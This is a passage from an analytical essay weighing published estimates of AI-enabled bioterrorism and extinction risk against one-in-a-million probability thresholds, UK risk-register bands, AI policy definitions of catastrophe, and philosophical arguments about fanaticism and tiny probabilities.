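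The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which probably drew their answers towards his. GovAI acknowledges this as a drawback of asking people who had studied the evidence in detail. The individual answers were also much further apart than one would guess from the medians. On some parameters, one reviewer's entire 90% interval lay above another's, so at least one of them was badly wrong or badly overconfident.

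The six experts estimated a smaller effect of AI on deaths than Righetti did. Their median probability tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Six is a small sample, and the two medians may not be consistent with each other because they come from separate answers. Still, someone who relied on these experts would attribute about 2,000 additional deaths a year to AI, not 12,000.

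### Older models of extinction

Righetti's model doesn't cover extinction-level attacks. The best-known estimates of their probability are older and don't account for current AI. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) made them in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* to compare the cost of preventing extinction with the cost of ordinary biosecurity. They used three different methods and described all the results as rough guesses.

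For one of its estimates, "Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity" uses the median answer from a 2008 conference survey, a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic causes human extinction by 2100, or about 2 in 10,000 a year. It warns that the survey answers were probably subjective and unreliable.

Another estimate, by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, starts from the risk of accidents in research on viruses that could cause a pandemic. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had put the annual chance that such an accident in the United States would cause a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that three-quarters of the research took place outside the United States. That gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity or permanently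 destroy civilisation, for a final range of 1.6 in 100 million to 8 in 10 million a year. They called the 1-in-10,000 figure "somewhat arbitrary" and deliberately conservative.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's third method extrapolates from smaller attacks and wars. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For chemical and biological terrorism that factor is about three, and the chance that an attack kills more than x people is x<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 0.000014 for 5 billion deaths. Assuming one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks this deadly cause extinction, they estimated the annual risk of extinction at 1.4 in a million.

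The same method applied to war starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance that a war kills more than 5 billion people. The other assumptions are that a war begins every two years, that biological weapons cause a tenth of these extreme death tolls, and that a tenth of those cases end in extinction. The resulting annual risk of extinction from biological weapons in war is 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 5 in 10 million.

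| Basis of the estimate | Annual probability of extinction | Relative to one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | about 2 in 10,000 | about 200 times higher |
| Research on dangerous viruses | 1.6 in 100 million to 8 in 10 million | lower |
| Power law for terrorism | 1.4 in a million | slightly higher |
| Power law for war | 5 in 10 million | half |

Only the power law for terrorism gives a figure specifically for terrorists, and it fits the historical record badly. If the chance that an attack kills more than x people is x<sup>−0.5</sup>, one attack in ten kills more than 100. At one attack a year, there should have been about five that large in the past half-century, but GovAI cites a count of nine deaths from all biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Under the formula, every attack kills somebody, but only one of the 42 incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used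 to estimate the frequency of attacks had killed anyone. Counting only lethal attacks, at a rate of one every 42 years, lowers the estimate from 1.4 in a million to about 3 in 100 million.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie's answer to corrections of this kind is that historical data cannot show the effect of technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. They considered such technology the main source of future risk. Their argument is a good reason to expect the true figure to be higher than the historical one, but it doesn't help estimate how much higher.

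### How wrong would the estimates have to be?

If Lewis's threshold of one in a million is read as an annual probability, GovAI's estimates are far above it. The baseline estimate of 0.15% would have to be 1,500 times too high for the true probability to be as low as the threshold, and the conditional estimate of 1.0% would have to be 10,000 times too high. The reviewers' medians for the two estimates would have to be 1,000 and 6,000 times too high, respectively. Even the bottom of Righetti's 90% interval for the baseline, 0.02%, is 200 times the threshold.

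The table shows how low each parameter would have to be to bring the baseline down to one in a million if only that parameter were wrong. It uses the values for biologists with doctorates because they contribute most of the risk. The values for the other groups would have to fall by the same factor.

| Parameter | Central estimate | 90% interval | Value needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 40,000 to 400,000 | 100 |
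| Laboratory success | 20% | 5% to 50% | 0.013% |
| Practical success | 65% | 40% to 100% | 0.04% |
| Motivated in a given year | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 33 million to 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 5 billion |
| An attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 10% to 40% | 0.013% |

The number of people cannot be wrong by a factor of 1,500, since US universities alone award about 3,000 relevant doctorates a year. Laboratory and practical success are hard to estimate, but the methods Righetti compared all produced estimates of at least 10% for trained biologists' chance of success in the laboratory, and about a fifth of the individuals in the terrorism database obtained the agent they sought. Either estimate could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten, but an error of 1,500 would mean that the work was practically impossible for people with years of training in it.

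The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic is more open to dispute. Respondents to the 2025 survey were split over whether any known virus would be suitable, and Righetti's 40% is a compromise between the two views. Someone 99% sure that no known virus is suitable would cut the estimate by a factor of only 40, and a cut by a factor of 1,500 would require more than 99.9% confidence.

The remaining factor is motivation, which GovAI lists among the parameters with the weakest evidence. An appendix to the report puts the average person's chance of seriously pursuing such an attack in a given year at about 1 in a billion, with a range from 1 in 50 million to 1 in 5 billion. The main text instead uses 1 in 33 million for science graduates, which is about thirty times as high.

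Recorded cases also suggest that the main figures may be too high. Applied to everyone in the three groups, the figures imply that two or three people worldwide start such a project every year. One database lists 13 cases of people who pursued biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024, or about one every two and a half years. Many attempts may never become public, but the gap is large.

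The baseline falls below one in a million only with the lowest figure for motivation that Righetti derived by any method, 1 in 50 billion. He reached that figure by counting adherents of three extreme ideologies and estimating how many would act on their beliefs, and he regarded it as too low because people have other motives too. If science graduates and the general public posed no threat, the biologists alone would leave the baseline at about 0.12%. If everyone, including the biologists, had the appendix's 1 in a billion chance of being motivated, it would be about 2 in 100,000, and with a 1 in 5 billion chance it would be 4 in a million.

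Some history also counts against such tiny rates. At 1 in 5 billion per person per year, 150,000 trained biologists would make one attempt every 33,000 years. Yet US investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, of sending the 2001 anthrax letters. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, and someone willing to mail it may be unwilling to start an epidemic. Still, the case makes it hard to be confident that the relevant motive appears only once in tens of thousands of years.

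The baseline would be 1,500 times too high if each of the five parameters were a little over four times too high, though an error in one parameter could not cause this alone. This is the most plausible way for the estimate to fail, because one person chose all the values and may have erred in the same direction each time. Even so, setting every parameter for every group to the bottom of its 90% interval gives about 3 in a million a year, which is still above Lewis's line.

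The model could also omit an obstacle. One reviewer objected that a virus, once made, still has to be turned into a usable weapon, and that state programmes had found this hard. Righetti counts some of this work under practical success. If he underestimated its difficulty, the true probability is lower, but this obstacle would have to stop all but one in 1,500 of the attackers who had overcome every other one. The estimate could also be too low. GovAI warned the reviewers that people who multiply the probabilities of many steps tend to get answers that are too low, because they forget that someone who has succeeded at the early steps is more likely to succeed at the later ones.

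The same test gives very different results for extinction estimates. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation from virus research, replacing the arbitrary fraction of 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 100 raises the whole range above one in a million, to between 1.6 and 80 in a million. Multiplying GovAI's conditional estimate of 1.0% by the original 1 in 10,000 gives almost exactly one in a million. That is probably too high, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie meant their fraction for global pandemics, and most epidemics with 10,000 deaths are much smaller than that.

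Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that uncertainty about an extremely low estimate should usually raise it. Someone who is 99% confident in their lowest figure, 1.6 in 100 million a year, and gives the remaining 1% to the conference survey's 2 in 10,000, should estimate the risk at about 2 in a million. The reasoning is valid, but nearly all of the resulting probability comes from a survey that its users considered unreliable. Giving the survey a weight of 0.1% would put the estimate below one in a million, and nobody has evidence to show which weight is right.

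## How safety practice treats risks of this size

In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Gregory Lewis argues that people and institutions routinely prevent, reduce or insure against risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, and that most of us consider this prudent. This is why he chose one in a million as his threshold. If he is right, anyone who calls probabilities in this range too small to act on has to explain why so much accepted safety work is not also a mistake.

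### Lewis's cases

A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and Lewis puts the chance of a failure on a typical flight at roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. He considers one in a million flights a comfortable upper bound for fatal crashes from engine failure, and the latest examples he could find were in the 1990s. Even so, airlines use aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. Each precaution alone adds little safety, since a pilot who skipped the training might well land safely anyway.

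Buildings are about as safe. Lewis suggests a rate of one disaster per million structure-years or lower, so we would expect at most one collapse a year among a million buildings. People respect careful inspectors even though a single careless inspection rarely leads to a collapse.

His third case is voting. One estimate of the chance that a single vote decides an election is k/n, where n is the number of voters and k is between 1 and 10, depending on how close the contest is. With 10 million voters, the chance is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. The expected benefit may be only a few cents to the voter, but it can be thousands of dollars to the whole population. People who vote because of the benefit to the population would have to stop if such probabilities did not count.

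Lewis's last case is asteroid defence. He puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" at between 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million per century. Astronomers have nevertheless searched for dangerous asteroids for decades, and engineers have recently tested ways of avoiding a collision.

### Is the caution rational or only common?

Aviation safety provides little evidence about how to treat a single event with a probability of one in a million, because a regulator is responsible for a very large number of flights. If engine failure caused one flight in a million to crash, an industry operating 30 million flights a year would expect 30 such crashes annually, so the regulator would face a near-certain loss. The same is true of buildings. Both cases are better evidence about individual contributions. Pilots and inspectors do work that will probably never make a difference, and nobody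 thinks them foolish for doing it. A biosecurity researcher who expects to contribute a tiny part of a larger reduction in risk is in a similar position.

An election is a single event, but people also vote out of duty or habit, and many do not vote. Asteroid defence is the closest parallel to preventing an extinction-level attack. The asteroid risk works out to between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion per year, 100 to 1,000 times below Lewis's threshold. If public approval of asteroid defence is good evidence, it supports a much lower threshold. However, people may approve of it mainly because it costs them little, and astronomers have far better data on asteroids than anyone has on engineered pandemics.

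Smith (2022), however, observes in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* that people commonly ignore small risks in their daily decisions. Common practice therefore can't settle the matter alone, since a critic could collect as many examples of people sensibly ignoring small risks as Lewis has of people sensibly taking precautions.

Lewis accepts that some of the caution may be excessive. Slightly laxer airline safety, for example, might save enough money to be worth a disaster or two a year. But he replies that such over-insurance would be a miscalculation, because its costs would exceed its expected benefits, and that nobody would need a separate principle against acting on small probabilities to reject it.

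Suppose a flight with 150 people aboard has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash that kills everyone. GovAI values a statistical life at about $8.75 million, a figure it takes from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. Governments infer such values from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death. At that value, the expected loss is about $1,300 per flight, and a precaution that removes a tenth of the risk is worth about $130, so an airline has good reason to buy it at $20 but not at $1,000.

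The reply assumes that expected value is the right standard, which someone who believes in probability thresholds denies. But that person then has to say that the airline should refuse the precaution even at $20, just because a crash is so unlikely. Few people would accept that, which supports Lewis better than the fact that airlines take precautions.

### De minimis rules

Some regulators ignore de minimis risks as a matter of policy, meaning risks so small that a decision-maker may legitimately disregard them. According to Fiksel in *De Minimis Risk*, US regulators became interested in the idea partly because Congress often wrote absolute requirements into the laws on environmental and technological risk. Agencies could not realistically satisfy these requirements, so they needed a point at which they could stop reducing a hazard.

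Regulators usually set thresholds for the risk to an individual. US agencies that regulate cancer-causing substances have often treated an added lifetime cancer risk of one in a million per exposed person as negligible. The UK's Health and Safety Executive regards a one-in-a-million risk of death per year as broadly acceptable. The two standards differ because the British figure is annual and adds up to about 70 in a million over a 70-year life.

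Neither threshold is the same thing as a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe. Consider three situations in which every person involved has exactly the same chance of dying:

| Situation | Risk to each person | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person runs a one-in-a-million risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0.000001 |
| A million people run that risk independently | 1 in a million | 63% | 1 |
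| There is a one-in-a-million chance that a million people die together | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 |

A rule based only on the risk to each person treats all three cases as negligible, even though someone will probably die in the second. A rule based on the probability that anyone dies dismisses the first and third but not the second. By expected value, the second and third are equally bad, and each is a million times worse than the first. Any worry about fanaticism concerns the third, where the expected death comes entirely from an event that will almost certainly not happen.

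The choice between these rules matters for AI-enabled bioterrorism. GovAI's baseline of 2,000 expected deaths a year, spread over about 8 billion people, gives each person a risk of 1 in 4 million, which is below the Health and Safety Executive's threshold. The estimate of 14,000 deaths if AI passes both of GovAI's capability tests gives about 1 in 570,000, slightly above it. An individual who ignores the danger is therefore behaving reasonably by an ordinary safety standard. But a per-person threshold is the wrong rule for a government, which is responsible for everyone at once and faces a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average.

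Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, object to such thresholds in any theory of how people ought to decide. They argue that the principle either tells people to ignore things they should not, such as a certain death, or is unusable by people with limited time and information. If a lottery kills exactly one of a million people, each person's risk is one in a million, so someone who disregards each risk separately disregards a certain death. Adding up all the risks first would avoid this, but nobody can list every risk that a decision affects.

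Terje Aven and Jan Seif responded that the de minimis principle is useful for handling risk in practice. In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) argue that it fails whether applied locally or globally. Their objection is most damaging to the principle as a standard of rational choice. An agency with a small staff may still need a cut-off to decide what to study first, provided it tracks how the excluded risks add up.

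### The UK's bands

The British government applies a practical cut-off of this kind to events. To enter the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document behind the public National Risk Register, an event generally needs at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year, according to a method paper supplied to the Covid-19 inquiry (UK government, 2024). The paper elsewhere writes this threshold as 0.00001%, which is 1 in 10 million, so even professional risk assessors can misstate a small probability by a factor of 100.

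A planned attack can qualify without meeting the numerical test if there is credible evidence that potential attackers have the intent and the capability, and that the country is vulnerable. Officials keep reviewing the risks that fall short and may add them later, so falling below the cut-off reduces the attention a risk gets but does not set its probability to zero.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) sorts the risks it includes into five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. These are probabilities over two years for malicious acts and over five years for accidents and natural hazards. At probabilities as low as the published estimates, the two-year figure is almost exactly double the annual one.

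| Estimate | Per year | Over two years | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large epidemic: upper limit for the least worried quarter of the follow-up survey | 0.005% | 0.01% | Below 0.2% |
| Lone attackers: GovAI baseline | 0.15% | 0.3% | 0.2–1% |
| Large epidemic: experts' baseline in 2025 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.2–1% |
| Lone attackers: GovAI's reviewers, if AI passes both tests | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1–5% |
| Lone attackers: GovAI, if AI passes both tests | 1.0% | 2% | 1–5% |
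| Large epidemic: experts, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 3% | 1–5% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen: biorisk experts | 0.013% | 0.026% | Below 0.2% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen: superforecasters | 0.00013% | 0.00026% | Below the entry cut-off |

The central estimates for limited-casualty attacks fall in the second-lowest band and would rise one band if AI gained the stated capabilities. This placement is uncertain because GovAI's 90% interval for the baseline, 0.04% to 2.8% over two years, spans three bands. Even the least worried respondents' upper limit of 0.005% a year is five times the entry cut-off.

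The comparison is also imperfect because the estimates cover the whole world, while the register mainly scores effects on the UK. If deaths were proportional to population, an epidemic that killed 10,000 people worldwide would kill about 85 in the UK, which would earn a middling fatality score. GovAI's average epidemic would kill about 21,000 there, far more than the 1,000 needed for the top score.

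By contrast, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction is slightly above Lewis's line but only about one-eighth of the British cut-off. The register would probably exclude extinction anyway, because officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and discount highly unlikely variations. Established practice therefore gives good support for planning against an attack that kills thousands to millions, but much weaker support for giving special weight to human extinction.

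The register's entries are broader than any of these estimates because they group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks together and include attacks by states. The Record, a news site, reported that the 2023 edition gave a larger-scale CBRN attack a 1–5% chance and the highest impact score. The UK government's *Smaller scale CBRN attacks*, an entry from that edition, states that no large-scale deliberate CBRN incident had occurred in the country. British officials were thus willing to assign a probability to an unprecedented attack and plan for it.

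They may have since lowered that probability. In 2025 the attack shared a band with a failure of the national electricity network, but the matrix in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) appears to place the attack in a lower band. The guide still lists CBRN attacks among the country's most significant risks. It gives a future pandemic a 5–25% chance over five years, or about 1–6% a year. Ordinary arithmetic therefore gives a natural pandemic a stronger claim on a limited budget than GovAI's baseline attack.

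### What counts as catastrophic

AI companies and legislators also set thresholds for the losses that deserve special treatment. GovAI quotes the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous AI capabilities, which counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets a much lower threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later amendments brought it closer to California's law.

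An attack could thus count as catastrophic under California law with a small fraction of the 10,000 deaths that GovAI's model requires. Every attack that meets GovAI's definition also meets California's casualty threshold, so a biological attack that is catastrophic under that law must be at least as likely as the epidemics in the model. It is probably more likely, because many smaller attacks meet only California's threshold.

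GovAI argues that an AI system that passed both its tests would meet OpenAI's definition because it would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, valued at about $100 billion. But that figure is an average over all possible years, while OpenAI's definition describes actual harm. Most years would have no such epidemic, and in a year that did, the deaths would far exceed OpenAI's threshold whether or not AI had made the attack more likely. The severity of a harm does not depend on its probability, and none of the three definitions includes a numerical probability. California's law requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

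## The case for and against giving tiny probabilities full weight

Legislators and regulators can act on a small probability without explaining why doing so is rational. Decision theorists have looked for an explanation, and they disagree about whether some probabilities are too small to be worth acting on, whatever the stakes.

### What a fanatic accepts

In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) defines fanaticism separately for gains and losses. A fanatic about gains accepts that for any finite good x and any probability p above zero, there is a finite good y such that a chance p of getting y is better than getting x for certain. A fanatic about losses accepts that for any finite loss x and any such p, there is a finite loss y such that losing x for certain is better than a chance p of losing y. The case for biosecurity spending concerns losses, since a government would accept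 a sure cost to avoid a possible catastrophe.

Both definitions cover every probability above zero, so one exception is enough to reject them. Someone who would act on a chance of 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> if the stakes were high enough, but never on a chance of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, is not a fanatic. A critic who rejects fanaticism therefore needs a separate argument that the Pascalian range includes the published estimates.

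Wilkinson (2020) defends the thesis in *In Defense of Fanaticism* but acknowledges how much it demands. In his main example, a donor can either give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or fund research into running human minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the research succeeds, infinitely many blissful lives will follow, though the example would also work with a large enough finite number. A donor who maximises expected value funds the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>, and so lets someone die for the sake of a project that will almost certainly fail. Wilkinson shares the intuition that this is wrong, but he thinks that every way of avoiding it is worse.

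### The continuum argument

The best-known argument for fanaticism does not assume that people should maximise expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) open *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* with a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its current value, so refusing seems foolish.

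| Swaps accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10<sup>693</sup> | just under 50% |
| 4,603 | 10<sup>4,603</sup> | just under 1% |
| 13,809 | 10<sup>13,809</sup> | just under 1 in a million |
| 50,000 | 10<sup>50,000</sup> | about 2 in 10<sup>22</sup> |

Someone who accepts all 50,000 swaps has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Each ticket seemed better than the one before, yet the last seems much worse than the first.

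Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. In a series of tickets where each offers a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize than the one before, a reckless theory ranks the last ticket above the first. "Recklessness" is their name for fanaticism. A timid theory holds that at least one swap to the next ticket is no improvement, however slightly the chance falls and however much the prize grows. A non-transitive theory allows every swap to be an improvement without the last ticket being better than the first. A theory that is neither timid nor non-transitive must be reckless, because enough improvements will lead to a ticket with any chance above zero, however small. The same three choices arise for losses, with years of suffering in place of years of happiness.

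Beckstead and Thomas give an example that makes timidity hard to accept. A raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to redesign the mechanism so that it saves 10,000 lives, but 1% of the time it fails and saves only 999. Nearly everyone would accept. The next redesign saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if it fails in the same rare way. After a thousand redesigns, the mechanism saves 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives, or none if it fails. The chance of saving anyone has fallen only from 10% to 9.9%. If a theory is timid about this pair of probabilities, it ranks the final version no higher than the original, which implies that at least one of those attractive redesigns was a mistake.

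### Lives that nobody can affect

Another argument for fanaticism assumes that events in a distant galaxy should not affect what we do here. Suppose a large project would create N happy lives with probability p, and a small project would create far fewer, n, with a much lower probability q. The large project is plainly better. Suppose also that n happy lives will exist in a distant galaxy exactly when the large project would succeed. Counting the whole universe, the large project gives a chance p of N + n lives, and the small project gives a slightly higher chance, p + q, of n lives. If the distant lives are irrelevant, the large project is still better, even though choosing it now means accepting a slightly lower chance of many more lives, as the devil's customer does at every swap.

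Wilkinson similarly argues that if fanaticism is false, the best choice today can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, which nobody can change. Opponents of fanaticism must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let an arbitrarily small difference in probability decide a ranking. Many of them must sometimes prefer a safe option even though they know that learning more about history would make them prefer the risky one, whatever they learned.

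Russell shows that the principle behind the galaxy argument cannot be true in general if only the number of happy lives matters. He starts with a gamble W, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, 2<sup>n</sup> happy lives result. Call this number w. Gambles X and Y use the same tosses and one extra coin:

| Gamble | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
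|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |

X and Y each give 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8 and so on, always one fewer than W gives with the same probability. W therefore stochastically dominates both: it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some. If distant lives are irrelevant, W here and W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But both arrangements give exactly 2w lives in every case, so one cannot be better than the other.

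Russell finds a similar conflict behind Wilkinson's argument about learning more history, and neither argument persuades him. But restricted versions of the same principles still support fanaticism when combined with stronger assumptions, and Russell says he does not know whether fanaticism is true.

### Intuition and the St Petersburg game

Most people who reject fanaticism reject it because its conclusions seem absurd. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about probability are unreliable. In studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. Many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk, and subjects in another study would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These findings are directly relevant to the bioterrorism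 estimates, though we can learn little from them about chances of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup>. If people wrongly treat a 1% risk to themselves as zero, they may be making the same mistake when they feel that a 1% risk of an epidemic is too remote to matter.

A more formal objection uses Russell's gamble W, a version of the St Petersburg game. Its expected number of lives is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 and so on, or 1 + 1 + 1 without end. Anyone who maximises the expected number of lives must prefer the game to any guaranteed finite number of lives, and therefore to every result the game could have. Beckstead and Thomas show that all fanatics face this problem, including those who do not maximise expected value. A fanatic can find a series of prizes such that they prefer a 1 in 2<sup>n</sup> chance of the nth prize to a guarantee of the previous one. They must then prefer a game that offers all these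 prizes to each of its possible outcomes.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, uses such games to build a money pump, a sequence of choices that leaves someone worse off than they needed to be. In a numerical version, n is the number of tosses until a blue coin lands tails. The fanatic must choose between a better blue ticket, which saves 2<sup>n</sup> + 2 lives, and a worse one, which saves 2<sup>n</sup> + 1. If she takes the better ticket, she sees the result and may then exchange it for a green ticket, which saves 2<sup>n</sup> lives, where n is now determined by new tosses of a green coin.

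Suppose the blue coin takes three tosses, so that the better ticket saves ten lives. The fanatic exchanges it for the green ticket, because she values the unplayed green game above any finite number of lives. She knows in advance that she would do the same after any other result. Taking the better blue ticket therefore amounts to taking the green one, which is worse than the worse blue ticket. So she chooses the worse blue ticket and saves one life fewer than if she had taken the better one and kept it.

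The fanatic could decide in advance not to exchange the ticket, but Tarsney doubts that an earlier plan should override what she now rationally prefers. He thinks her best reply is that nobody can expect to avoid every such loss in games with infinitely many possible outcomes. The reply has some force, and the money pump is a much better reason to doubt fanaticism as a universal principle than to distrust a calculation about an epidemic, which can kill only a finite number of people.

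Infinite stakes cause a further difficulty. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given a few weak assumptions, a fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good to a certainty of any finite good. Barrett (2024) objects in *In Defence of Moderation* that a fanatic would in practice have to spend all her effort pursuing slight differences in the probability of infinite value.

Barrett calls any theory that rejects fanaticism moderate. He argues that the supposed problems with moderation either affect only some moderate theories or affect fanatics nearly as much, so they give no reason to abandon common sense. In his central case, a donor can save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of producing 10<sup>27</sup> happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, but Barrett thinks the donor should save the 1,000 because the research is so unlikely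 to succeed. He would fund it if the chance of success were 90%, so his view still lets him care about enormous stakes.

### Bounded utility and its cost

The standard way to avoid fanaticism is to cap utility, the number that a decision-maker assigns to each outcome and multiplies by its probability. Utility rises with the value of an outcome but need not rise in proportion. If utility has an upper limit, a small enough chance of even the best outcome is worth less than a sufficiently good outcome that is certain.

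The drawback of a limit is that further gains or losses near it hardly count. Suppose that the disutility of x deaths is x / (x + 1,000,000). A million deaths then have a disutility of 0.5, all 8 billion people dying has a disutility of about 0.9999, and no number of deaths reaches 1. Someone who uses this formula would rather toss a coin to decide whether everyone dies than lose one million people for certain, because half of 0.9999 is slightly less than 0.5. Beckstead and Thomas consider such risk-seeking among terrible outcomes especially implausible. With a higher limit, the same problem would still arise, but for larger disasters.

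Barrett describes an equally strange result for gains. In the example, a person is almost certain that the world contains 10<sup>10</sup> happy lives, but thinks there is a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance that she is the only person in it. She can choose either to add 10<sup>60</sup> lives if the world is large or to add one life if she is alone. If 10<sup>10</sup> lives already brings utility close enough to its upper limit, a bounded utility function favours the second option. Bounded utility is meant to stop people from chasing remote possibilities, but here it favours a 10<sup>−18</sup> chance of a trivial gain.

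### Tarsney's middle position

Tarsney argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. He rejects fanaticism because of the money pump, but he takes the arguments for it seriously. The one he finds most compelling relies on the principle that two options are equally good if they give every individual the same chances. By this principle, the certain death of one person chosen at random from a million is exactly as bad as a one-in-a-million chance that all million die. The same holds for any larger group, so even the tiniest chance of a disaster is as bad as one certain death if the disaster is big enough.

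Tarsney replies that people may reasonably care about how individual fates are combined. They may, for instance, want above all to reduce the chance that everyone dies, even when each individual's chance of dying stays the same. On his view, a government may treat a mass-casualty event as worse than the same expected number of scattered deaths.

He rejects anti-fanaticism for a different reason. He explains in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that most real choices slightly change a probability that may itself be large, as when one vote slightly raises a candidate's 50% chance of winning. To resist fanatical reasoning in practice, one must therefore hold that a large enough guaranteed improvement beats a small enough shift in probability, whatever the stakes.

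This principle leads in a circle. Suppose an anti-fanatic holds that adding 20 happy years to human life always outweighs a one-in-a-million shift in probability between any two outcomes. She faces a million equally likely futures, all containing many long lives. The first deal adds 20 years to every future but takes 20 million years from one of them. She accepts because that future has only a one-in-a-million chance of happening. She then accepts the same deal for each of the other futures in turn. After a million deals, every future has gained 20 years a million times and lost 20 million years once, so she is back where she started, even though she judged every deal an improvement.

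Tarsney thinks that between these extremes, people may use a bounded utility function with a high or low limit, or leave some comparisons unsettled. They may even follow expected value for any finite list of options. A theory this permissive gives little guidance, but Tarsney also argues that uncertainty about the rest of the universe brings most reasonable theories close to expected value in practice.

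### What the dispute implies for a risk of 1% or 0.1%

The disputed cases involve probabilities such as 10<sup>−18</sup> or 10<sup>−100</sup>, but some of the theories also differ from expected value at probabilities of 1% or 0.1%. The table shows how many certain deaths would be as bad as a chance of 2.5 million deaths under four ways of weighing risks. 2.5 million is the average toll of an epidemic in GovAI's model.

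| Way of weighing the risk | 1% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 25,000 | 2,500 |
| Bounded utility, with half the limit reached at 1 billion deaths | 24,900 | 2,490 |
| Bounded utility, with half the limit reached at 1 million deaths | 7,200 | 710 |
| Risk-weighted utility, cautious version | 49,800 | 5,000 |

Bounded utility gives almost the same answers as expected value when the limit is high. A low limit reduces them by about 70% at both probabilities, because the reduction depends on the size of the loss. A critic who wants to dismiss the risk on this basis has to argue that the two-millionth death matters much less than the first, not that the probability is too small.

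Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted utility, which Beckstead and Thomas discuss, adjusts the probabilities themselves. In a simple cautious version, the decision-maker squares the chance of avoiding the worst outcome. A 1% risk of that outcome then has a weight of 1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup>, or 1.99%, so she would pay almost twice as much to remove it as she would if she maximized expected value.

A theory that ignores probabilities below some threshold could exclude either risk if the threshold were high enough. But Barrett, who is most attracted to a theory of this kind, regards 1% as above any plausible threshold. Under Tarsney's permissive view, a government may give a 0.1% risk the full weight that expected value would, or somewhat less. A critic who accepts that view can disagree with the government's attitude to risk but cannot call it irrational.

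Fanaticism also requires stakes that can grow without limit, but the death toll of a limited-casualty attack is bounded. If the devil started with 1,000 certain deaths and multiplied the toll by ten at each swap, it would exceed the world's population at the seventh swap, while the probability was still above 99%. Even someone who maximised expected value and counted only people now alive would accept 1,000 certain deaths to remove a chance of losing everyone only if that chance was greater than 1 in 8 million. GovAI's baseline of 0.15% a year is 12,000 times that.

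## Rules for ignoring small probabilities, applied to the estimates

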